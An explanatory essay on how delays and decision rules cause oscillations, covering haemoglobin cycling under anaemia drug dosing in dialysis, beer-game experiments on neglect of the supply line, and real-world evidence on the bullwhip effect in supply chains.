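Maturation is only part of the delay, because the extra cells also take time to build up in the blood. Suppose a doctor permanently raises a dose, the first extra cells reach the blood after two weeks, and each lives for 80 days. Four weeks after the change, the blood contains only 14 of the eventual 80 days' worth of extra cells, less than a fifth of the full effect. The rest takes until week 14 to appear. A doctor who looks at a blood test taken at four weeks could easily decide that the increase was too small.

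Overshoots are also slow to correct. The doctor can stop the drug but can't remove the extra cells, so the level falls only as old cells die.

### How dosing rules produce cycles

Jörg, Fuertinger and Kotanko (2023), in *Mechanisms of hemoglobin cycling in anemia patients treated with erythropoiesis-stimulating agents*, reduced the problem to a small model. Its main equation gives the rate at which haemoglobin, h, changes:

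dh/dt = λ + μ·φ(e(t − τ)) − η·h

Here λ is what the body produces without the drug, and η is the rate at which red cells die. The middle term is the drug's effect, which depends on e, the amount of drug in the body, τ days earlier. The function φ converts that amount into an effect between 0 and 1, and μ is how strongly the patient responds.

The model also includes a dosing rule that resembles common clinic protocols. Every two weeks, the clinic raises the dose by one step if haemoglobin is below 10 grams per decilitre (g/dl) and lowers it by one step if haemoglobin is above 11. If the level reaches 12, the clinic stops the drug until the level drops below the target range.

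This rule does not account for recent dose changes, so the protocol in effect has a β of 0. A patient whose level is too low gets another dose increase at every visit until the earlier ones begin to work.

With the model's standard settings, haemoglobin stayed close to the target. When the researchers made the simulated patient three times as responsive to the drug, haemoglobin and dose both went into lasting cycles. High responsiveness acts like a high α because each dose change makes a bigger correction. Doubling the time between doses, and therefore between adjustments, stopped the cycles because each change had more time to affect haemoglobin before the next decision.

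An earlier simulation pointed to a similar trade-off. In *Reticulocyte dynamic and hemoglobin variability in hemodialysis patients treated with Darbepoetin alfa* (2013), Forni, Bianchi and colleagues recall that giving the drugs more often made haemoglobin steadier in their model, but that adjusting the dose more often cancelled some of the benefit.

Large swings in haemoglobin are common in real patients. In *Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability*, Fuertinger, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite Fishbane and Berns's 2005 paper on haemoglobin cycling as evidence that the swings affect most people on dialysis. At the five American clinics they studied, 59% of patients had fluctuating haemoglobin, defined as a difference of at least 1.75 g/dl between the highest and lowest readings and a level that was changing noticeably more than 60% of the time.

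It is harder to show that dosing causes the swings. Jörg and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1,134 patient records, most covering more than a year. In their model, cycling makes haemoglobin and dose move in opposite directions. The records showed the same pattern, with the average correlation between the two ranging from just below 0 in patients with few cycles to about −0.5 in those with the most.

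But illness could produce a negative correlation too. If an infection lowers a patient's haemoglobin and the clinic responds with more drug, the dose is high while haemoglobin is low, even though the dose did not cause the drop. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from the records what caused any particular swing. They still attribute "a considerable portion" of the cycling to the dosing loop, but don't estimate how much.

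### Illness, iron and payment rules

Several other things can change haemoglobin levels. *Intercurrent events and comorbid conditions...*, a 2009 analysis of 5,592 dialysis patients in European drug trials, reports that illness influences how much a patient's level varies. Bleeding lowers haemoglobin directly, and the Mayo team found that sudden drops usually coincided with hospital stays and repeated blood tests. Changes in the amount of fluid in the body also dilute or concentrate the blood, which can change a reading without any change in the number of red cells.

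The body needs iron to make haemoglobin. Infection and inflammation can keep the body from using its iron, and the drug then seems to stop working. If a clinic responds by raising the dose, haemoglobin could overshoot once the iron becomes available again.

These causes can combine with the effects of dosing. Jörg and colleagues simulated a sudden loss of blood in patients with different characteristics. Some returned to the target quickly, some went through many shrinking cycles, and others cycled indefinitely. The blood loss started the swing, but the patient's response and the dosing rule determined how long it lasted.

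Money has also influenced dosing. Nephrology News & Issues (2014), a trade publication, describes these drugs and intravenous iron as dialysis units' main source of profit until 2011, when Medicare, the American public insurer, changed how it paid for them. It says economics had driven dosing more than pharmacology had. A profit on every dose could explain why clinics gave too much of the drug, but not why the same patient's level would rise and then fall.

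Payment rules could also cause swings. Rogers and colleagues report that from 2011 Medicare penalised clinics if too many patients had haemoglobin outside 10 to 12 g/dl. That gave clinics a reason to stop the drug abruptly when a patient approached the upper limit. In Jörg's model, if the top of the target range is close to the level at which the drug is stopped, treatment stops repeatedly, and after each stop the dose climbs slowly back to the right level.

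### The Mayo Clinic's model

When the Mayo project began in 2007, the team suspected that the swings were related to how long the drug stays in the body. After building its model, the team attributed them to dosing that ignored how red cells develop and to a lack of iron when the cells needed it.

The team fitted the model to each patient's past doses and haemoglobin readings, then searched for a dosing schedule that would keep the patient's haemoglobin in range. The clinic followed the schedule strictly and used weekly blood tests to check the model's predictions. A single low reading is no reason to raise the dose if the model predicts that enough new cells are already on the way. A manager with a β of 1 behaves the same way, and Sterman cites the work as an example of the structure he studied in supply chains.

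The tests also helped the team find other problems. Of the 18 patients whose results differed from the model's predictions, 13 had received the wrong dose or been dosed at the wrong time, four had new medical conditions, and one case remained unexplained.

*Biomedical system dynamics to improve anemia control* (McCarthy et al., 2014) compared results across eight dialysis facilities with about 300 to 340 patients a month. In early 2007, under the old protocol, 69% of patients were in the desired range and 26% were above it. In early 2010, 83% were in range and 6% were above it. Average drug use fell by about 40%.

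By subtraction, the share of patients below the range appears to have risen from about 5% to about 11%. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from lowering everyone's haemoglobin, which simply cutting doses could also do. Rogers and colleagues, whose figures run to the end of 2009, found no significant change in the share of patients with low levels. They also show three patients whose swings became much smaller, but three are too few to show how common this was.

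The project had no control group, and doctors elsewhere also had reason to give less of the drug after trials published in 2006 and 2009 raised concerns about high haemoglobin. Three of the seven people who wrote the 2011 account worked for a private firm, and commercial development of the system was under way. Rogers, Gallaher and Dingli (2018) were still fairly cautious about the cause, writing that standard protocols ignore the body's delays and "appear to contribute to, if not cause" the variation.

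### A randomised trial

In a stronger test, Fuertinger and colleagues randomly assigned 96 dialysis patients whose haemoglobin had been fluctuating, half to doses recommended by software and half to the clinics' usual protocol, for 26 weeks. Both groups had a haemoglobin target of 10 to 11 g/dl. The software modelled each patient's red cells, simulated how haemoglobin would respond to different doses, and made a new recommendation every two weeks. Clinicians overrode 31 of its 561 recommendations.

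| | Software | Usual protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Readings in the target range | 47% | 38% |
| Patients with fluctuating haemoglobin | 45% | 82% |
| Standard deviation of haemoglobin (g/dl) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Monthly drug dose (micrograms) | 69 | 91 |

All the figures except those for fluctuating patients are medians. The difference in dose could be due to chance, although it was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for body weight.

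Everyone in the trial had fluctuating haemoglobin beforehand, and 18% of the usual-protocol group stopped fluctuating even though the clinics chose their doses the same way as before. In a study without a control group, like Mayo's, those patients would have counted as successes. The usual protocol was also more sophisticated than the rule in Jörg's model, because it used up to three recent readings and their trend. The trend gives some indirect information about the supply line, since a rising level suggests that more new cells may be coming.

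The trial had weaknesses. Staff knew which group each patient was in, and the company that ran the clinics belonged to the same corporate group as the software's developers. The usual-protocol group also included more people with diabetes, but adjusting for this hardly changed the main result. The trial was too small to show whether steadier haemoglobin prevents deaths or heart disease.

It still gives the best indication of how much dosing contributes to fluctuations in haemoglobin. The software reduced the share of patients with fluctuating haemoglobin by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 54). In this selected group, better dosing removed a little under half of the fluctuation under the usual protocol. The rest may come from illness, bleeding and other disturbances, or from imperfections in the software.

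Accounting for the delay may not explain all of the improvement, because the software also learns how strongly each patient responds to the drug. Gaweda, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Individualized anemia management in a dialysis facility*, argue that standard protocols fail because they overlook differences in how patients respond. To separate the two effects, a trial would need to compare the full software with a version that learns each patient's response but ignores cells still in the marrow.

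The trial also compared the software with a written protocol, so it doesn't measure how much of the supply line doctors would count when choosing doses unaided. The investment game is better evidence that people neglect a supply line they can see. The anaemia studies show that a similar omission can be built into a rule, so that even a careful clinician who follows the rule will repeat it.

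## Beer games in which demand is known

Players in Sterman's 1989 game did not know demand in advance, and it doubled without warning to 8 cases a week. Even a rational retailer might have raised the forecast and ordered more than that for a while. Croson and Donohue note that players often blame the bullwhip effect on this mix of changing demand and missing information.

Some features of a supply chain lead even rational managers to amplify demand. These are called the operational causes of the bullwhip effect, and forecast updating is one of them. The beer game's rules already exclude the others, so to remove this one, researchers only had to tell players what demand to expect. If demand varies randomly around a constant average that everyone knows, the cheapest policy is a fixed order-up-to rule, which does not amplify orders. Any remaining amplification must come from how people make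 decisions.

### Demand between 0 and 8

In April 2002, Croson and Donohue ran this version with 44 business undergraduates at the University of Minnesota, in 11 teams of four. They told all the students that customers would order between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every whole number equally likely, and kept this written on the board throughout the game. The game lasted 48 weeks, and every team faced the same random sequence of customer orders. Each student earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $20 that depended on the team's costs, so even a team that had fallen behind had a reason to keep costs down.

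The variance of orders rose at 27 of the 33 steps (82%) from one stage to the next. It averaged 10.7 for retailers and 58.0 for manufacturers, who played the factory role. The demand sequence, which Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) reprint in *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*, has a variance of about 6.9. The retailers knew the pattern of demand, and the variance of their orders was about one and a half times that of demand. For manufacturers, it was more than eight times that of demand.

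To see what players responded to, Croson and Donohue fitted a rule to each player's orders, with separate weights for the stock, the supply line and several other quantities. Both weights would be −1 for someone using the order-up-to rule, who would order one case less for each extra case in stock or on order. The average weights were −0.24 for the stock and −0.03 for the supply line, so ten extra cases in stock reduced the average player's order by 2.4 cases, while ten extra cases on order reduced it by 0.3. Dividing the average supply-line weight by the average stock weight gives a β of about 0.13, which is lower than Sterman's 0.34, although the two methods differ.

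All 44 players gave the supply line less weight than the stock. For some the difference was tiny. One distributor had weights of −0.24 on the stock and −0.23 on the supply line, and so counted nearly everything on order. Eighteen players had a positive supply-line weight, as if they ordered more when more beer was already coming. These positive weights may partly be an artefact, because a player who has ordered heavily for several weeks has a large supply line and may still be ordering heavily. Orders and the supply line can therefore rise together however well the player tracks what is on order.

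Croson and Donohue also tried the game with 20 members of a professional association for logistics managers. They dropped one of the five teams because its distributor and manufacturer had colluded, though that team still had the worst result. Of the 16 remaining players, 15 underweighted the supply line, with average weights of −0.18 for the stock and −0.02 for the supply line. The variance of orders rose at 9 of 12 steps, and by less than it had among the students. These players were unpaid volunteers, and many already knew the game and had come to learn how to run it, so familiarity with the game may explain the smaller rise in variance more than work experience does.

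### Everyone's stock on display

A player who orders 10 cases and receives 6 can't tell why 4 are missing. A player who could see the supplier's backlog might realise that they were only late and didn't need reordering. Croson and Donohue tested this with another 44 students on the same day as the student games. These students' screens showed a bar chart of the stock or backlog of all four team members.

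The chart did not correct the underweighting. Of the 44 players, 42 still gave the supply line less weight than the stock, with average weights of −0.19 for the stock and −0.03 for the supply line. But the chart did not show players the total they themselves had on order, so this did not directly test the effect of displaying the supply line.

Orders did swing less, mainly at the stages farthest from the customer. The table gives the average variance of orders.

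| | Own stock visible | All stocks visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | −6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | −9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | −52% |
| Manufacturer | 58.0 | 36.4 | −37% |

The distributors' figure of 47.8 does not fit the ratios elsewhere in the paper, which imply about 39, but a fall from 39 to 23 would still be large. The reduction was statistically significant for distributors and manufacturers together, but not for retailers and wholesalers. Croson and Donohue suggest the players far from the customer used the chart to anticipate orders. A manufacturer who sees that the retailer and wholesaler have plenty of beer can guess that a surge in the distributor's orders won't last.

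The overall benefit of the chart is less certain than the 2006 paper suggests. Croson and Donohue reported a p-value of 0.028, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the chart had no effect. Katok and colleagues recalculated it from the original data as a two-sided test and got 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. They then repeated the experiment at two universities and called the result a partial replication. The median variance of orders was 17.6 with the chart and 20.5 without it among 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas (p = 0.22), and 19.8 with it and 30.9 without it among 224 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (p = 0.048).

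Some of the Dallas students played from home. Croson and Donohue (2022) suggest in *Response to Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”* that sitting in the same room may reassure players that their teammates know the rules and are paying attention. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two groups also differed in other ways.

Gonçalves and Moshtari (2021) reopened the question of whether extra information helps people count the supply line. In *The impact of information visibility on ordering dynamics in a supply chain*, they reanalysed these games together with an earlier experiment by Croson and Donohue on sharing retail sales figures. They analysed all the players together instead of fitting a separate rule to each. Players with more information reacted less strongly to their own stock and paid more attention to the supply line,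 particularly at the stages far from the customer. The original comparison had found almost no change in the average supply-line weight, so any improvement from the stock chart alone was probably small.

### A constant demand of 4

Players who are told that demand will be between 0 and 8 still face the difficult calculation of how much beer to keep in case several busy weeks come in a row. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue, Sterman and a colleague (2014) removed this problem too by having customers order exactly 4 cases every week. They ran four experiments this way, with 40 students in each. They announced the demand publicly, displayed it on every screen and quizzed the students on it before the game, and every student passed. Students had no time limit on their decisions.

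In the baseline experiment, the game also began in balance. Every order and shipment already in the system was for 4 cases, and nobody had any stock or backlog. A team whose members ordered 4 cases each week would have finished the 48 weeks at zero cost.

None of the ten teams came close. The researchers excluded two teams as outliers because their orders were so extreme. In one of them, the wholesaler ordered 30,000 cases in a single week, although the retailer never ordered more than 36. In the other eight teams, factories ordered an average of 19 cases a week, their peak orders averaged 215, and the median team's cost was $9,151. Orders became more variable at 79% of the steps up the chain. Sterman, writing for MIT Sloan, reports that 22% of participants placed orders of more than 100 cases, over 25 times the constant demand.

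The researchers fitted Sterman's ordering rule to each player and found a median α of 0.47 and a median β of 0.08, so a typical player ordered nearly half of the gap each week and counted about a twelfth of the supply line. For 60% of players, β was statistically indistinguishable from zero. S′, the combined target for stock and supply line, had a median of 4.4 cases. With 16 cases needed on order, a β of 0.08 accounts for only about 1.3 of that. The rest suggests that players wanted about three cases in reserve, though this estimate is rough because it combines medians.

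The players' own explanations fit this. Some wrote in a questionnaire that they knew ordering 4 was best but did not trust their teammates to do it. One retailer tried to keep 4 cases in stock "just in case something happened along the line". 72% of players ordered something other than 4 before they saw any change in their stock, deliveries or incoming orders. Most of them did so in the first week, and about three quarters of them ordered too much.

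In this game, such precautions create the shortages they are supposed to prevent. Suppose the retailer orders 8 cases to put 4 in reserve. The wholesaler has no stock and receives only 4 cases that week, so it ends the week owing the retailer 4. To cover this real shortage, it orders more from the distributor, which has no stock either. A wholesaler that ignores the supply line will then keep reordering beer it has already ordered. The retailer, still without a reserve, may also order again.

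The researchers attribute coordination risk to two sources. The first is that players may not know the best rule, or may not know that their teammates know it. The second is that players may doubt their teammates will follow the rule even if everyone knows it. The other experiments reduced these doubts or gave players some protection against their teammates' mistakes.

### The best rule, automated partners and extra stock

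In the second experiment, the researchers publicly explained the cheapest rule before the game, which was for each player to order just enough to bring the total beer in stock and on order to 16 cases, or 12 for the factory. The median standard deviation of orders fell from 15.7 to 5.4. The median cost fell to $3,396, but this drop was not significant at the 0.05 level.

Yet players counted hardly any more of the supply line. The median β was 0.10, even though the instructions told them to include everything on order and gave the exact total to aim for. This is strong evidence that the underweighting doesn't come simply from not knowing what to do.

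The announcement taught each player the rule and also let them know that their teammates had heard it, so we can't tell which made orders steadier. Another experiment could separate the two effects by explaining the rule to each player privately.

In the third experiment, the researchers teamed each student with three computer players that always followed the best rule, and told the students so. Ten students played in each of the four roles. Because their customers were computer players, students in the upstream roles always received orders for 4 cases, unlike their counterparts in the baseline teams. The fair comparison is therefore with baseline retailers, who also received orders for 4 every week. The median standard deviation was 1.7 for the students with computer partners and 3.9 for the baseline retailers, a significant difference. It was 2.5 for retailers who had heard the rule but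 had human partners, which was not significantly different from 1.7 (p = 0.43).

Nine of the 40 students with automated partners played perfectly, ordering 4 cases every week, so the researchers couldn't estimate a β for them. The median β for the other students was 0.14, which somewhat understates how well the whole group did.

The fourth experiment again used human teams with no announced rule, but each player began with 12 cases in stock instead of none. The median standard deviation fell from 15.7 to 3.8, and the median cost fell from $9,151 to $1,890. Both differences were statistically significant. Keeping 48 cases in the chain for 48 weeks costs $1,152, so the buffer itself would have accounted for more than half of the $1,890.

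The researchers call this buffer *coordination stock*. Unlike ordinary safety stock, which protects a firm against uncertain demand or deliveries, it protects against other people's ordering mistakes. It saved money here partly because a backlogged case cost twice as much as a case in stock. A firm whose goods are perishable or otherwise expensive to hold might do better to accept the swings.

The table sets out the changes in orders and in the ordering rule. Each p-value compares the experiment with the baseline.

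| | Standard deviation of orders | Baseline equivalent | Median α | Median β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.7 (retailers 3.9) | | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Best rule announced | 5.4 (p = 0.012) | 15.7 | 0.28 (p = 0.12) | 0.10 (p = 0.63) |
| Automated partners | 1.7 (p = 0.012) | 3.9, retailers only | 0.24 (p = 0.067) | 0.14 (p = 0.27) |
| 12 cases of starting stock | 3.8 (p = 0.001) | 15.7 | 0.26 (p = 0.07 to 0.09) | 0.24 (p = 0.14) |

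The standard deviations are medians, and those for whole teams are averages of the four roles' medians. All the figures exclude outliers, but Croson and colleagues got similar results for the variability of orders when they included the outliers.

### Calmer reactions

Orders became much steadier in all three treatments, but none of the changes in β was statistically significant. β may still have changed, since it was three times as high with extra stock as in the baseline and the estimates for individual players were imprecise. But even a β of 0.24 is far from full counting of the supply line, so better counting probably explains little of the improvement.

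In the baseline, 72% of people ordered something other than 4 cases before anything had changed, compared with 75% when everyone had heard the rule and 69% with automated partners. Even students who knew that their partners would play perfectly ordered extra beer. Croson and colleagues speculate that an instinctive fear of unreliable partners may persist when there is no reason for it. Curiosity or boredom could also make someone order 6 cases instead of 4, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

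People seem to have reacted less strongly to a gap once it appeared. The median α fell from 0.47 to between 0.24 and 0.28. None of these differences reached the usual significance level either, but all three were large and in the same direction. They are also large enough to matter for stability. For a single manager with a four-week delay and a β of 0.08, the method used for the shop example gives a stability limit of about 0.50. An α of 0.47 is just below this limit, which falls when suppliers run short and deliveries take longer, while an α of about 0.26 is much further below it.

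Players who counted little of the supply line (low β) did not deliberately compensate by correcting gently (low α). No test found a significant correlation between α and β, so the lower α probably reflects a calmer mood.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers simulated a team in which all four players used the median baseline values. The swings grew over the 48 weeks, and factory orders first peaked at 16 cases. Reducing α to 0.28, the median value when everyone had heard the rule, lowered that peak to 10 and cut the team's cost by 19%, from $1,650 to $1,332. The median cost of real teams fell by 63%, from a much higher starting point, so a lower median α accounts for only part of the improvement. Players on real teams differ from the median, and one who orders hundreds of cases can ruin the game for everyone.

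In this game, underweighting therefore seems to make the chain unstable when something disturbs it, while distrust arising from coordination risk may cause some of the disturbances and make people react to them more strongly. Distrust could also be enough to produce the bullwhip effect without underweighting. Croson and colleagues cite a proof by Su (2008) that coordination risk can produce the effect among imperfectly rational managers even if suppliers fill orders immediately.

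### How players react to a backlog

If calmer reactions make orders steadier, unsteady orders may come from players panicking when they run out of beer. Croson and colleagues compare a player without stock to a driver who follows too closely and has to brake hard whenever the car in front slows down. If so, people would correct more aggressively when they have a backlog.

Oliva and Gonçalves (2005), in *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains*, also expected to find this. They used 25 games played by Harvard MBA students, with a pair of students in each role. Demand was unknown, as in Sterman's game but unlike in the constant-demand experiments. They analysed all the players together and allowed the response to stock to differ between players with beer in hand and players with a backlog.

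They found the opposite of what they expected. While players still had stock, each one-case drop in stock raised their order by about a fifth of a case. Once they had a backlog, its size made no detectable difference to their orders. A player who owed customers 30 cases ordered about as much extra as a player who had just run out, roughly 1.7 cases a week on top of the last order received. At the earlier rate, the player with the backlog would have ordered about 8 extra cases.

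The same analysis strengthens the case that players neglect the supply line. Sterman's method could not give a β below zero, so it would assign a β of zero to a player whose orders rose with the supply line, which raises the average. Oliva and Gonçalves estimated β without this restriction and found that only factory players allowed for the supply line at all, perhaps because their deliveries always took the same time.

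A weak reaction to backlogs is sensible for someone who ignores the supply line, because it limits how much they reorder. In simulations, the players' average rule cost only 2.5% more than the cheapest rule that ignored the supply line, a difference that was not significant. Apart from underweighting the supply line, the players' main mistake was to aim for too much stock, which made their orders to suppliers more variable.

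In *Do Managers Overreact When in Backlog?*, the published version of the research, Oliva, Abdulla and Gonçalves (2022) again found that players ordered less aggressively in backlog and became insensitive to its size. They explain this weak reaction differently, suggesting that an emotional response to the shortage keeps people from taking in how large it is. Either explanation counts against the idea that the typical player panics and orders more and more as the backlog grows.

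Some players clearly did overreact, however. Oliva and Gonçalves excluded four of their original 29 games, three because the orders varied so much, and these are the games most likely to contain panic. In the constant-demand experiments, Croson and colleagues found strong evidence that about a fifth of players raised their targets when orders surged or deliveries slowed. Allowing for this greatly improved the model's fit for the wholesaler who had ordered 30,000 cases, and for that team's distributor. These players were trying to build up far more stock than they needed. Such hoarding is a different mistake from underweighting the supply line. Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, point out that hoarding can be rational when customers compete for limited supplies. It was never rational in the game, because each supplier had only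 one customer.

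## The bullwhip effect in real firms

Real firms often compete with other customers for a supplier's goods. They also have to forecast changes in demand, pay for every delivery and buy at prices that vary. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) showed in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* that each of these conditions can produce the bullwhip effect even if every manager is rational and counts everything on order.

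Their argument starts with a retailer who causes no bullwhip effect. Past demand doesn't help her predict future demand, her supplier never runs out and always takes the same time to deliver, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. Her cheapest policy is a fixed order-up-to rule, so each order replaces what customers bought. Dropping these conditions one at a time gives the four operational causes: forecast updating, shortage gaming, order batching and price changes.

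The same researchers wrote a version for managers, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), which opens with the example of Pampers diapers. Babies use diapers at a steady rate, and Procter & Gamble's executives found that retail sales fluctuated only moderately. But distributors' orders varied a surprising amount, and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more. Procter & Gamble called this the bullwhip effect. The example includes no figures and doesn't show which cause was responsible, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of why it occurs.

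### Forecast updating

Suppose a shop sells 10 more packs of diapers than usual one week, and the manager knows from experience that half of any such rise carries over into the next week. She expects to sell 5 extra packs next week, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on. If deliveries take four weeks, the order she places now has to cover the next five weeks, in which she expects to sell about 9.7 extra packs. She therefore orders 10 extra packs to replace what she sold and 9.7 more for the weeks ahead, so the supplier sees her order rise by nearly 20 packs.

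She has made no mistake. With these numbers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an amplification ratio of about 2.9. If deliveries were immediate, the ratio would be 1.75, because she would have to forecast only one week ahead.

This manager knows exactly how demand behaves, but most managers have to estimate it from recent sales. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) worked out what happens when a manager forecasts demand by averaging the last p weeks and sets her target for stock and supply line at L times that average. L is the delivery time plus one week. If demand varies randomly from week to week around a constant average, then:

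amplification ratio ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For L = 4 and p = 10, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32, or 2.12. Her orders have more than twice the variance of her customers' orders, even though she counts the whole supply line.

*The Bullwhip Effect* shows where the formula comes from. Under an order-up-to rule, each order replaces last week's sales and adds any change in the target. Suppose again that customers buy 10 extra units one week. Her ten-week average rises by 1, so her target rises by 4, and she orders 14 extra units. Ten weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and she orders 4 units fewer than usual. In general, each order is 1.4 times last week's demand minus 0.4 times demand in the week that has just dropped out of the average. Demand in the two weeks is independent, so the variance of her orders is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times the variance of demand. The true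 ratio can be higher if she also adjusts her safety stock as her forecast errors change.

Counting the supply line can't remove this source of amplification. It keeps her from ordering twice to fill the same gap, but the gap has grown because she now wants 4 more units in stock and on order than she did last week. In Sterman's ordering rule, she has β = 1, but her target S′ keeps changing.

Using a short average is rational only if the manager has reason to think the usual level of demand shifts from time to time. If demand varies around a constant average, the best forecast uses as many weeks as possible. The formula gives 1.48 with 20 weeks and 3.88 with only 5. A manager who sticks to a short average in a stable market is overreacting to noise, which is a different error from neglecting the supply line.

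The amplification grows along a supply chain. Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* gives versions of the formula for several stages. With three stages like this one, each forecasting from the orders it receives, orders at the far end have at least 9.5 times the variance of customer demand. If the retailer shares her forecast with the other two stages, the ratio is about 6.3. Sharing helps because the other stages no longer mistake one another's reactions for changes in demand, but each stage must still adjust its target when the forecast changes.

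Lee and colleagues offered forecast updating as another explanation for what Sterman's players did. The three had played the game themselves and agreed that players also tend to disregard beer they have already ordered. The later games with a known, constant demand rule out forecasting as the whole explanation.

### Batches and discounts

Most firms don't reorder every day, because each order costs money to process and shipping in a full truck is much cheaper per unit than in a half-empty one. Suppose 20 shops each sell about 10 units a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and reorder every five days. The effect on their supplier depends on which days they order.

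If four shops order every day, the supplier's daily orders have a standard deviation of about 13 units, the same as the shops' combined daily sales. If each shop orders once a week on a randomly chosen day, the standard deviation is about 90. If they all order on Mondays, it is about 400, because the supplier receives orders for about 1,000 units that day and none for the rest of the week. These figures apply the formulas of Lee and colleagues, who report that firms commonly order at the same time. Many factories run their planning software once a month and send out orders at about the same time, and some manufacturers receive over 70% of a month's orders in its last week. Salespeople add to the rush by closing deals just before their quotas are due.

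Discounts have a similar effect. Suppose a shop sells 10 units a week and keeps its inventory position at 30 when the price is normal. When the manufacturer offers a discount, the shop saves money by raising that position to 100. It orders 80 units at once and then nothing for seven weeks, while its customers keep buying 10 a week.

The managers' version of the paper cites an estimate that 80% of transactions between manufacturers and distributors in the grocery industry were purchases made ahead of need, usually because of a good price. One soup maker's sales rose every winter, but its shipments to distributors varied far more than its sales. Manufacturers caused many of these swings themselves by running promotions. Procter & Gamble responded by cutting its list prices by 12% to 24% over three years and offering far fewer deals. In 1994 it reported its highest profit margins in 21 years,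 though margins can rise for many reasons.

### Phantom orders

When a product runs short, many suppliers give each customer the same fraction of what it ordered. Suppose ten retailers each want 200 units and the supplier has 1,000. If they all order 200, each gets 100. A retailer who orders 400 while the others order 200 gets about 182. The others can work this out too, and if everyone orders 400, each gets 100 again. But the supplier now has orders for 4,000 units, twice what its customers want.

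The extra units are phantom orders, which customers place to get a larger share of a scarce product and don't expect to receive in full. In the model of Lee and colleagues, retailers limit how much they inflate their orders because the supplier might have enough to deliver everything. Customers who can freely cancel orders or return goods have little reason to limit the inflation.

When Hewlett-Packard couldn't make enough LaserJet III printers, orders surged, and its managers couldn't tell how many were real. Many resellers cancelled their orders once the company stopped rationing the printers, and the excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost it millions of dollars. In the 1980s, computer makers who feared a shortage of memory chips placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest.

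These examples rely on what companies told the researchers or the press. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) say in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* that economists had measured the other three causes in real data, but nobody had shown that shortage gaming existed. They looked for it in daily records from April 2011 to the end of 2014, covering 73 large Chinese supermarkets supplied by one warehouse in Shanghai.

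Each morning, software recommended how much of each product a store should order. The software ignored the warehouse's stock, but the store's staff could see it and changed about a tenth of the recommendations. When the warehouse's stock of a product was in the lowest tenth of its usual range, the warehouse filled only 36% of orders, compared with 95% at other times. The chance that a store would order the product on a given day rose from 9.6% to 12.8% when stock was this low. Of the 61 stores with the most data, 60 ordered more often when the warehouse was running low.

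The stores ordered early to get stock before it ran out. They did not inflate their orders as Hewlett-Packard's resellers did, because the warehouse filled orders in the sequence it received them, and a store that asked for too much would receive all of it. Bray and colleagues estimated that this early ordering raised their measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%.

The study is especially useful here because about 95% of deliveries arrived within a day. The stores had almost no supply line to neglect, so underweighting it can hardly explain the runs. How calculated the runs were is less clear. The study's model treats stocking up as rational, but nervous staff would have ordered in much the same way.

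### How common the effect is

Companies that suffer from the bullwhip effect are more likely to become case studies, so examples like these can't show how common it is. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of the goods flowing into entire American industries with the variance of those industries' sales. Wholesale industries amplified the variability of demand, but most manufacturing industries did not, and retail industries generally did not.

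Of the 75 industries, 39 amplified demand when predictable seasonal swings were left in the data, and 61 did when they were removed. A toy maker can start production for Christmas in the summer, which makes its output steadier than its sales. It can't prepare in the same way for a toy that unexpectedly becomes popular. An industry can therefore smooth seasonal swings while amplifying surprises, and whether it amplifies demand overall depends on which are larger.

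Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, repeated the analysis for individual firms, using the quarterly accounts of more than 4,000 public American companies from 1974 to 2008. They found that 65% of firms amplified the variability of demand. The variance of orders was 15.8% higher than that of demand for the average firm, and 6.7% higher for the median firm. Firms varied widely, with a standard deviation nearly three times the average.

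The table gives the average change in variance between demand and orders, as a percentage of the total variance of demand. The last two columns don't add up exactly to the first because of how the researchers limited the influence of extreme values.

| Sector | Total | Unpredictable part | Seasonal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | −3.2% | +8.3% | −12.5% |
| Wholesale | +17.8% | +20.2% | −3.6% |
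| Manufacturing | +19.6% | +22.2% | −3.9% |
| Mining, oil and gas | +10.0% | +11.3% | −1.8% |
| All firms | +15.8% | +19.6% | −5.0% |

Retailers come out close to zero because they smooth the seasons so strongly. Even they amplify what they can't predict.

Bray and Mendelson could also explain why industry figures differ so much from firm-level ones. When they combined firms into narrow industry groups, average amplification fell from 15.8% to 5.5%. It fell to 1.2% in broader groups and to −1.7% in the broadest. Surprises differ between firms, so they largely cancel out when firms are combined, but seasonal swings happen at the same time and don't.

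An industry can smooth demand even when every firm in it amplifies demand. In a hypothetical industry of 100 identical firms, each firm's demand has a seasonal variance of 1 and a random variance of 4. Its orders have a seasonal variance of 0.5 and a random variance of 6, so its amplification ratio is 6.5/5, or 1.3. The seasonal swings move together across firms, so adding up the firms multiplies the seasonal variance by 10,000. The random swings are independent, so their variance is multiplied by only 100. Total demand therefore has a variance of 10,400 and total orders have a variance of 5,600, a ratio of 0.54.

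Both ways of counting are valid. A supplier deciding how much capacity to build has to cope with all the variation, including predictable seasonal peaks such as Christmas. The unpredictable variation is more relevant to a study of managers' judgment, and it should be measured with data from the firms that make the decisions.

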